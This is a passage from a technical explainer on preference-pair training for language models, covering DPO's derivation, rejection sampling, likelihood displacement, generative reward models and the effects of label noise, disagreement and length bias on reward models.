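No response in the DPO training had more than three headings, yet the trained model wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. This strongly supports the claim that pairs can move a model beyond both of their responses, and it illustrates why that is dangerous. A demonstration with three headings shows roughly how many to write, whereas a pair shows only that more is better, with no limit. SFT was also imprecise, since the model wrote 24.6 headings after training on responses with nine, but it moved the model toward its examples.

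In a test closer to ordinary use, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO with those answers as the chosen ones raised the score from 63.9 to 64.3, while DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels makes it unlikely that DPO would have helped regardless of which answers were labeled as chosen.

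The largest experiment started from the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint. The original recipe takes responses from strong models, including some with more than 70 billion parameters, and has GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without using a judge. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the SFT checkpoint scored 57.2 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 57.5. DPO on the Qwen pairs raised the Tulu checkpoint's score to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. The method worked even though GPT-4o would have chosen the larger model's response in only about 80% of the pairs.

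They then built 21 datasets from all possible pairings of seven Qwen models. The trained model improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, but larger gaps helped little more. Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen response came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected responses were much better than anything the Tulu model could write, so DPO was training it to avoid good behaviour.

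In the same experiment, SFT on Qwen responses helped only when they came from a model stronger than the Tulu checkpoint, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Better demonstrations therefore do make a better model, but DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model gained more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one.

That last comparison favors DPO in two ways. For each chosen model, Geng and colleagues report DPO's best result over several possible rejected models, while SFT had only one set of responses. They also note that the Tulu checkpoint had already gone through SFT on stronger data, including human-written and GPT-4o responses, so more SFT had less to add. The results are good evidence that training on pairs is a better next step than more imitation of mediocre responses. But every model in these experiments had already been instruction-tuned,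 so the results don't show that pairs could replace the first round of SFT.

### A simplified proof

Geng and colleagues also prove that the effect can occur in a much simpler model, a yes-or-no linear classifier. Each classifier is a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. The cosine of that angle is $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse teacher.

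Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse teacher's moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference always points partly towards the correct direction, because $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ is positive, however bad both teachers are. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \text{noise} > 0$$

where the noise term is large when the teachers' errors line up with the student's own.

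If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.10. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, they hardly ever line up with the student's when there are many dimensions, and in 2,000 dimensions the noise is typically around 0.01. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student. Training for too long still does harm, because the teachers' errors eventually add up.

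The assumption of random errors is weak for language models, which learn from similar web text and often from each other's output, so they are likely to share mistakes. If both teachers and the student have learned that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, the difference between the teachers' responses will not correct that mistake.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

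DPO uses the pairs to improve the language model without training a reward model. Training one first can seem unnecessary, because a reward model learns about people's preferences only from the same pairs, so its scores for new responses can't add any information about the annotators. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and then ask why training a reward model first still helps in practice.

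The core of the proof treats a policy as a reward model by taking the log-probability of a response as its score, $r(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$, and fitting that score to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Reinforcement learning then maximizes this reward plus a bonus for keeping the responses varied. Under this objective, the best policy for any reward $r$ gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x, y)}$. Since $e^{\log \pi} = \pi$, reinforcement learning returns the same policy that was fitted to the pairs. The separate reward model therefore adds nothing, provided that it can express exactly the same preferences as the policy and that both stages find the best solution. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO with a reference model.

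One could turn demonstrations into pairs by marking each demonstration as chosen and the model's own response as rejected. For a simplified version of this method with a linear loss, Swamy and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as in plain SFT. Pushing down the model's own samples cancels out on average because the model's probabilities must add up to 1. In this simplified case, rejecting a response without judging it adds nothing to the demonstration.

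In practice, training a reward model first helps. Swamy and colleagues trained two policies from the open Pythia models, using the 2020 summarisation comparisons. The first learned from the human-labelled pairs with DPO. For the second, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one, and ran DPO on these new pairs with the same settings and number of steps. GPT-4o preferred the second policy's summaries more often, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of human data. A reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned from the human pairs directly.

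Researchers had proposed several explanations for this kind of gap, and the team tested or argued against five of them.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| Fresh responses are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs |
| DPO on old pairs fails to keep the policy near the SFT model | Both methods used the same safeguard, and the gap remained |
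| Fresh responses make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling their number by adding prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | With pairs from the SFT model alone, a reward model still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

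Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. To reject D, a reward model needs to have learned that a sea-reflection answer is wrong. A policy has to assign good probabilities at every step of an answer. After "The sky is blue because", for example, it must rate each possible next word by the quality of all the responses that could follow. Training on a limited number of pairs therefore produces a fairly good reward model more easily than a fairly good policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under that reward model, instead of searching through every policy that would fit the pairs.

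One team trained a policy on preference pairs and found that its log-probabilities scored held-out pairs less accurately than a separate reward model from the same checkpoint. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries may not need the larger network.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, summaries were only two words long, and the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference a summary reproduces in order. To judge by this measure, a model would need the reference, which it could then output as its summary. The reward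 model brought no improvement on this task, but another epoch of ordinary DPO did, so the policy still had room to improve.

Both tests came out as predicted, but the results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of pairs covers more of what the policy might write. Fresh responses would then matter less even if judging and writing were equally hard in both tasks. GPT-4o also wrote, ranked and evaluated the two-word summaries, whereas people had labelled the pairs in the main experiment. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model receives the post and the summary but not the reference, so it may have scored summaries too inaccurately to help, which would be expected under any theory.

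Swamy and colleagues say they can't rule out contributions from the other factors. Their explanation also implies that the gap should close once there are enough pairs to teach the policy everything directly. But the gap showed no sign of closing in their data, and they take this to mean that summarisation would need far more comparisons than the 2020 project collected.

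## Methods that combine preference pairs with supervised training

The chosen response in a preference pair is complete, so developers can use it as a demonstration. They can also use a demonstration as the chosen response in a pair, or add the SFT loss to a preference loss. Some reward models write out a judgement before giving a verdict, and developers can train those first on example judgements and then on preferences.

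### SFT on chosen responses

The simplest method discards the rejected responses and runs ordinary SFT on the chosen ones, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that a chosen response isn't necessarily good. In the six sky pairs, A wins three times, B twice and C once. One training example in six would therefore be the overly technical C, and the model would learn nothing from D's three losses.

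In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used this method as a baseline. They started with an SFT model that already summarized Reddit posts. Fine-tuning it on the chosen summaries from the 2020 comparisons did not significantly improve it. Many of those summaries came from similar SFT models, so the model may have had little to learn from them.

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses is more useful when there is no SFT model yet. Rafailov and colleagues had none to match Anthropic's dialogue pairs, so they made one this way from a 2.8-billion-parameter base model. The same step can harm a model that already writes better answers than the chosen responses, as Geng and colleagues found when those responses came from weaker models.

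### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling uses a reward model to select better demonstrations:

1. The SFT model writes $N$ responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model trained on preference pairs scores them.
3. Developers keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt and discard the rest.
4. They fine-tune the model on the responses they kept, using the ordinary SFT loss.

For the sky prompt, A scores highest and becomes the demonstration. The prompts need no human labels, and developers can repeat the procedure with the improved model.

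The returns diminish as $N$ grows. On average, the best of four responses is at the 80th percentile of what the model writes, and the best of 128 is at the 99th, for 32 times as much sampling. Selecting the best of $N$ also moves the distribution of responses only a limited distance from the SFT model. The KL divergence is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 1.2 for $N = 8$ and 3.9 for $N = 128$.

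Rafailov and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to each test prompt, without the fine-tuning step. On the dialogue task, performance stopped improving at around 128 responses per prompt. They consider it impractical to generate that many responses for every user request, whereas rejection sampling needs the extra responses only during training.

The main limitation is that the reward model can only select from responses the language model already generates. If all $N$ responses contain the false claim that the sky reflects the sea, the selected response will too. The method also turns the reward model's mistakes into demonstrations. For example, if the reward model scores responses that mention rainbows too highly, the new training set will contain too many of them.

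### Demonstrations as chosen responses

Developers can also build pairs from demonstrations, by marking each demonstration as chosen and a model's answer to the same prompt as rejected. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did this with expert answers in a study from September 2026. They wanted a model to answer ethical and religious questions in line with a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and jurisprudence. Seven experts worked on the data for about a year:

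1. An expert entered a question, and a website showed answers from three language models side by side.
2. The expert marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The team kept only questions with at least one unacceptable answer.
3. For each of these questions, an expert wrote a new answer, revised a model's answer or approved one unchanged.
4. The resulting answers became demonstrations. The team also used them as chosen responses, paired with the answers that experts had marked unacceptable.

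This produced 2,782 demonstrations and 5,386 preference pairs, without a separate round of labelling for the pairs. The chosen response came from an expert in 91% of the pairs, and both responses came from models in the other 9%.

The team then trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. All three went through SFT and DPO on a large general dataset. The baseline had none of the new data, the second version had the demonstrations, and the third had both the demonstrations and the pairs. Three senior experts compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them.

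| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against demonstrations and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Demonstrations against demonstrations and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The demonstrations clearly helped, though the average answer also grew from 152 words to 340, and the experts tended to prefer longer answers. The further gain from the pairs was not statistically significant ($p = 0.166$), but the experts' agreement on this comparison was barely better than chance (kappa 0.036), so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nearly all the chosen responses had already been used as demonstrations, so the pairs mostly added examples of what to avoid. Sencar and colleagues also found signs that the pairs made some answers worse.

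Pairs like these can teach a model to identify who wrote a response instead of which response is better. If experts wrote every chosen response and a language model wrote every rejected one, any difference between the two groups predicts the label, including sentence length, a favourite opening or the use of footnotes. A reward model could use these differences to rank almost every held-out pair correctly. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy generates all the responses, and the reward model would give higher scores to those that sound most like the experts, whether or not they are right. DPO on such pairs would mostly teach the experts' style, which SFT on the experts' answers already does.

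To prevent this, some pairs need to have two responses from the same kind of author, or a human-written response that loses. The 2020 summarisation data had both, because labellers compared the human-written references with model summaries and could prefer either. In Sencar and colleagues' data, the 9% of pairs with two model responses provide partial protection. Experts also based some of their answers on a model's text, and a language model lightly edited all the finished answers. Sencar and colleagues did not test whether a reward model trained on these pairs learns more than authorship. One way to test this would be to have the model compare two expert answers, one of which contains a deliberate error.

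### Deriving DPO from the KL penalty

DPO combines the two kinds of training in its loss function. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective that reinforcement learning maximises in RLHF. For a prompt $x$, that objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

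Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator resembles a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

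$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

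If the SFT model writes only the four sky responses, with the probabilities in the third column, the best policy depends on $\beta$ as follows.

| Response | Reward | SFT model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 40% | 98% |
| B | 0.7 | 30% | 42% | 44% | 2% |
| C | 0.1 | 20% | 16% | 9% | below 0.1% |
| D | −0.4 | 40% | 19% | 7% | below 0.1% |

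At $\beta = 0.5$, B is still more likely than A despite its lower reward, because the SFT model generates B three times as often. A response with zero probability under the SFT model would stay at zero whatever its reward.

With real responses, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. RLHF therefore approaches the best policy by trial and error. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

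$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

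This is the reward model loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this score the implicit reward. A copy of the SFT model becomes the policy, and the original stays fixed as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in both denominators. The two are identical at the start of training, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693.

The gradient shows how DPO relates to SFT. For one pair, it is

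$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

where, as in reward model training, $w$ is the predicted probability of the rejected response winning. Following the first term alone would be SFT on the chosen response. The second term is the same kind of step away from the rejected response. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weighting by $w$, the model could degenerate.

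On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best temperature. In a separate test, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The DPO and PPO models had at most 6 billion parameters. DPO's derivation also makes the strong assumptions that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training finds the best policy. DPO's main limitation is that it learns only from stored pairs, which may not resemble what the policy currently generates.

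### Why chosen responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how far the chosen response has gained on the rejected one. It can therefore fall while both become less likely. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and the following log-probabilities:

| Model | Chosen response | Rejected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −40 | −42 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | −38 | −50 | 0.313 |
| Policy 2 | −45 | −57 | 0.313 |

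Policy 2 has the same loss as policy 1, but it is about 150 times less likely than the SFT model to write the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, regardless of what happens to the chosen response's probability. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both dropped sharply after DPO.

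The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the preference pair doesn't determine whether those are good. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely.

According to *From r to Q* (2024), some of the decline is expected when the reference model comes from SFT on the chosen responses. SFT has already made those responses about as likely as it can on average, so almost any further change makes them less likely. More precisely, for responses drawn from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. When the researchers skipped the SFT stage, the implicit rewards became positive instead.

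However, prior SFT cannot be the only cause. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same decline, which they call likelihood displacement, in base models that had not been through SFT. They produced it by training a model with DPO on a single prompt in each run. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training taught it to prefer one single-word answer to another.

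| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

The probabilities show the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs. In the first row, the change is harmless because the model still agrees. In the third row, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

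Razin and colleagues trace the decline to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. If the hidden states for the two responses point in nearly the same direction, the update that lowers the rejected response also lowers the chosen one. To measure this, they add up the hidden states over the tokens of each response, giving $H_c$ and $H_r$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

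They then trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with CHES scores varying between groups. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the decline.

A test on safety training shows the practical risk. Researchers had two chat models answer each harmful request twice, marked refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO on the pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, although the training was meant only to make them refuse.

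Likelihood displacement isn't always harmful. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that the displaced probability usually goes to acceptable responses in that setting.

### Adding an SFT term

The usual remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

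In the earlier example, policies 1 and 2 no longer have equal losses. With $\lambda = 0.03$, the SFT term adds 1.14 to the first loss and 1.35 to the second, so training now favours policy 1, which keeps the chosen response likely. *3D-Properties* (2024) shows that this term also matters late in training. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, DPO's gradient on the chosen response vanishes, but the SFT term continues to raise the chosen response's probability.

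The weight $\lambda$ on the SFT term needs careful tuning. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested values from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, with 0.03. At the start of training, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss when $\lambda$ was 0.5, so it was only about 6% as large when $\lambda$ was 0.03.

In Razin and colleagues' safety test, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training without the term on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Choosing pairs with clearly different responses therefore worked better than adding the SFT term. The term also reintroduces the main weakness of imitation, because it pulls the policy towards the chosen responses even when they are worse than what the policy can write.

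### Training reward models to write judgements

Generative reward models generate their assessments as text, so developers can first train them with SFT on example judgements. Developers can then use preference pairs to check the verdicts, and reward the judgements that pick the preferred response.

Some of these models read two responses and pick the better one. They can learn directly from pairs, but ranking many responses takes many comparisons. Others score one response at a time, which is faster, but their training normally requires ratings. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the second type using only pairs, starting with 73,381 from public datasets.

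1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the pairs eight times each. The team set aside 20,853 pairs that it got right between one and six times for reinforcement learning, which left out the easiest and the hardest.
2. For the remaining pairs, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a judgement of each response, with a score out of 10. The team kept the 17,817 pairs in which the scores differed by more than two points, giving about 35,600 judgements for SFT.
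3. After SFT, the new reward model wrote several judgements of each response in the reinforcement learning pairs. Each judgement combined fixed criteria, such as correctness, with criteria that the model wrote for that prompt.
4. A judgement of the chosen response earned a reward if its score was above the average score of the rejected response. A judgement of the rejected response earned one if its score was below the chosen response's average. The reward was 1.2 for a margin of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one.

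Suppose three judgements give sky response A scores of 9, 8 and 6, and three others give D scores of 7, 5 and 6. D's average is 6, so the judgements of A receive rewards of 1.4, 1.2 and 0. A's average is 7.67, so the judgements of D receive rewards of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.2. This requires knowing only that A should score higher than D, not what score A should get. When the team instead gave a reward of 1.3 for any positive margin, the 8-billion-parameter model's performance collapsed late in training.

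The team also trained conventional reward models on the same pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B without further training | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Conventional, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 14B without further training | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Conventional, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 |

PaTaRM did worse than the conventional models on RewardBench but better on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses to test whether style misleads the judge. Unlike the conventional models, PaTaRM also learned from judgements written by a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its gain on RM-Bench comes from its reinforcement learning method.

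Jian and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, a random choice won 14.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, the conventional 8B reward model's choice won 14.7%, and PaTaRM's won 20.0%. When the stronger GPT-4o mini wrote them, the choices of both 8B reward models won about 59.9%. The type of reward model may matter most for rejection sampling when the responses vary widely in quality.

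In another experiment, the team randomly reversed half of the preference labels, which leaves no information in them. The conventional model dropped to chance level, while PaTaRM recovered after an initial fall. The team attributes this partly to ranking ability that the model already had from SFT. However, writing judgements slowed the team's reinforcement learning runs, from 987 seconds per step with the conventional model to 1,230 with the 8B PaTaRM model.

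A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning, which PaTaRM's reward misses because it depends only on the scores. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, address this with DeCert, which trains a judge on the quality of its explanations as well as its verdicts. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while response B makes a conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two judgements prefer A, but one points out the error and the other treats five minutes as correct, preferring A mainly for its presentation. Training on verdicts alone would reward both judgements equally.

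DeCert scores each explanation from 0 to 1 on whether its claims are true, whether it covers the important differences, and whether its claims support the verdict. The quality score $Q$ is the geometric mean of these three scores, so the others cannot offset one very low score. In the example, $Q$ is 0.98 for the first judgement and 0.49 for the second.

The training data came from about 12,000 HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons. For each one, GPT-4o wrote three judgements and Qwen3 8B wrote five. The team ranked them by

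$$\frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

where $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict therefore always ranks above a wrong one. The best judgements became about 10,000 SFT examples, which is rejection sampling applied to judgements instead of answers. The team then built about 8,000 pairs for DPO. Most set the best judgement against the worst when some verdicts were right and others wrong. About 3,000 came from comparisons in which all eight verdicts were right, and these set a good explanation against a clearly worse one.

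The table shows accuracy on the HelpSteer3 test set. The last column counts only comparisons that the judge got right in both orders of the two responses.

| Judge | Original order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| After SFT | 70.1% | 54.1% |
| After SFT and DPO | 73.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.2% | 53.6% |
| After SFT | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| After SFT and DPO | 71.5% | 62.9% |

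SFT helped Llama much more than Qwen. Five of every eight candidate judgements came from Qwen3 8B, so its SFT examples may have contained little new to it. DPO then raised Qwen's accuracy in both orders by nine points, even though the team had not trained the judge on swapped responses.

The pairs of correct judgements also seem to improve accuracy. Adding them to verdict-only training raised Llama's accuracy in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. But this also increased the number of pairs, which may account for part of the gain.

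DeCert's main limitation is that language models also score the explanations. GPT-4o mini lists the important differences that a good explanation should cover. On 500 human-annotated examples, it found only 29% of the issues the annotators had identified, and the larger GPT-4o found 30%. Sun and colleagues caution that a better explanation does not prove that the judge reached its verdict for the reasons it gives.

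## Errors and biases in preference pairs, and how datasets are filtered

All of these methods assume that the chosen response is the better one, but often it isn't. A labeller may click on the wrong response, have unusual tastes, or choose a false answer because it is long and tidy. These problems affect the reward model in different ways, and collecting more pairs helps with only some of them.

### Random errors

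Suppose that labellers pick the wrong response by accident in a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs. If a response would win with probability $p$ without mistakes, it wins in the data with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

The reward model fits $p'$, so it learns a score difference of $\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. Sky responses A and D differ by 1.6 points, so A should win 83.2% of the time. With 20% errors, A wins only 0.8 × 0.832 + 0.2 × 0.168 = 69.9% of the time, and the learned difference falls to 0.84.

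| True score difference | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1.6 | 1.18 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 4.0 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |

Small reward differences are multiplied by about $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Large ones shrink proportionally more, because the learned difference cannot exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 when 20% of labels are wrong. People make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs, so the bottom row probably overstates the shrinkage.

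Random errors don't change the order of the responses as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but they do increase the number of pairs needed to learn it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, comparing two responses of nearly equal quality with the same precision takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many with 20% errors. The errors also shrink the differences between the reward model's scores, which makes the reward weaker relative to the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Halving all the score differences has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty's coefficient.

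### Disagreement between people

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but the labellers have different preferences. 70% are parents, who prefer A to the technical response C nine times out of ten, and 30% are physicists, who prefer C nine times out of ten. A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons. A panel made up only of parents, with 30% of its labels flipped by accident, would produce the same figure.

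A developer can't tell these two cases apart from the pairs alone. Asking the same people again would help, because a careless labeller would often give a different answer, while a physicist would usually pick C again. More careful labelling fixes errors but not disagreement. If the labels contain errors, the learned difference of 0.66 understates everyone's actual preference. If the labellers disagree, it is an average that describes neither the parents nor the physicists, and to do better the reward model would need information about who is asking.

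*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports an experiment in which people and language models relabelled a set of human-verified pairs. People working without language models matched the verified label in 81% of pairs with an objective answer and 76% of subjective ones. Taste can't explain much of the 19% mismatch on objective pairs, so most of it is presumably error, either in the new labels or in the verified ones. People and language models working together, with similar verified pairs as examples, matched the verified label in 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. The comparison probably favours this combination, because annotators had used the same kinds of tools to produce the verified labels.

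The team also tried mixing pairs that expressed opposite preferences. The resulting reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. The team gives no figures, but the result makes sense because if the labels cancel out on content, formatting may be one of the few features that still predict them.

### Length

A bias that most labellers share doesn't cancel out, so collecting more pairs from the same source would not help, as with biased AI labels. If people choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the reward model learns a bonus of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ for being longer. A shorter response that is better by 0.3 points would then score about 0.1 points lower than the longer one.

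A consistent bias can make a reward model less accurate than guessing, but random errors alone would not. The Skywork team trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets. The model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF picked the response people preferred in only 41.9% of comparisons on one benchmark. The team doesn't investigate why, but labels that favor cautious responses may conflict with what people usually want from a chatbot.

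In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. But a preference for longer responses isn't always a bias, since the extra length can hold useful content, so researchers have to separate length from quality to measure the bias.

RM-Bench does this with correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt, each written in several styles, from short and plain to long with headings and lists. In easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The table shows accuracy in per cent, as reported by the Skywork team and by Jian and colleagues.

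| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 8B without further training | 79.5 | 70.8 | 62.8 |
| Conventional reward model from Qwen3 8B | 84.6 | 70.1 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM 8B | 82.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama 3.1) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first model in the table, an earlier one from the Skywork team, chose the wrong answer in most of the hard comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter model did little better than chance on them. These were among the best open reward models before the second Skywork series, so the problem remained in 2025.

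### Formatting

The two conventional Qwen rows suggest that reward models can pick up this bias from the pairs. Training on preferences raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the correct response was more elaborate and lowered it by 6.6 points when the correct response was plainer. The 14-billion-parameter version gained 4.8 points and lost 8.7 in the same two cases. Some of the change may come from replacing written judgements with a single score, because PaTaRM was trained on the same pairs and improved in all three columns.

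RM-Bench's three difficulty levels don't separate length from formatting. Geng and colleagues' experiment, in which the model came to turn nearly every word into a heading, does show how strong the effect of formatting alone can be. This can happen even if no labeller likes headings that much, as long as chosen responses usually have slightly more of them than rejected ones.

### Agreement with the user

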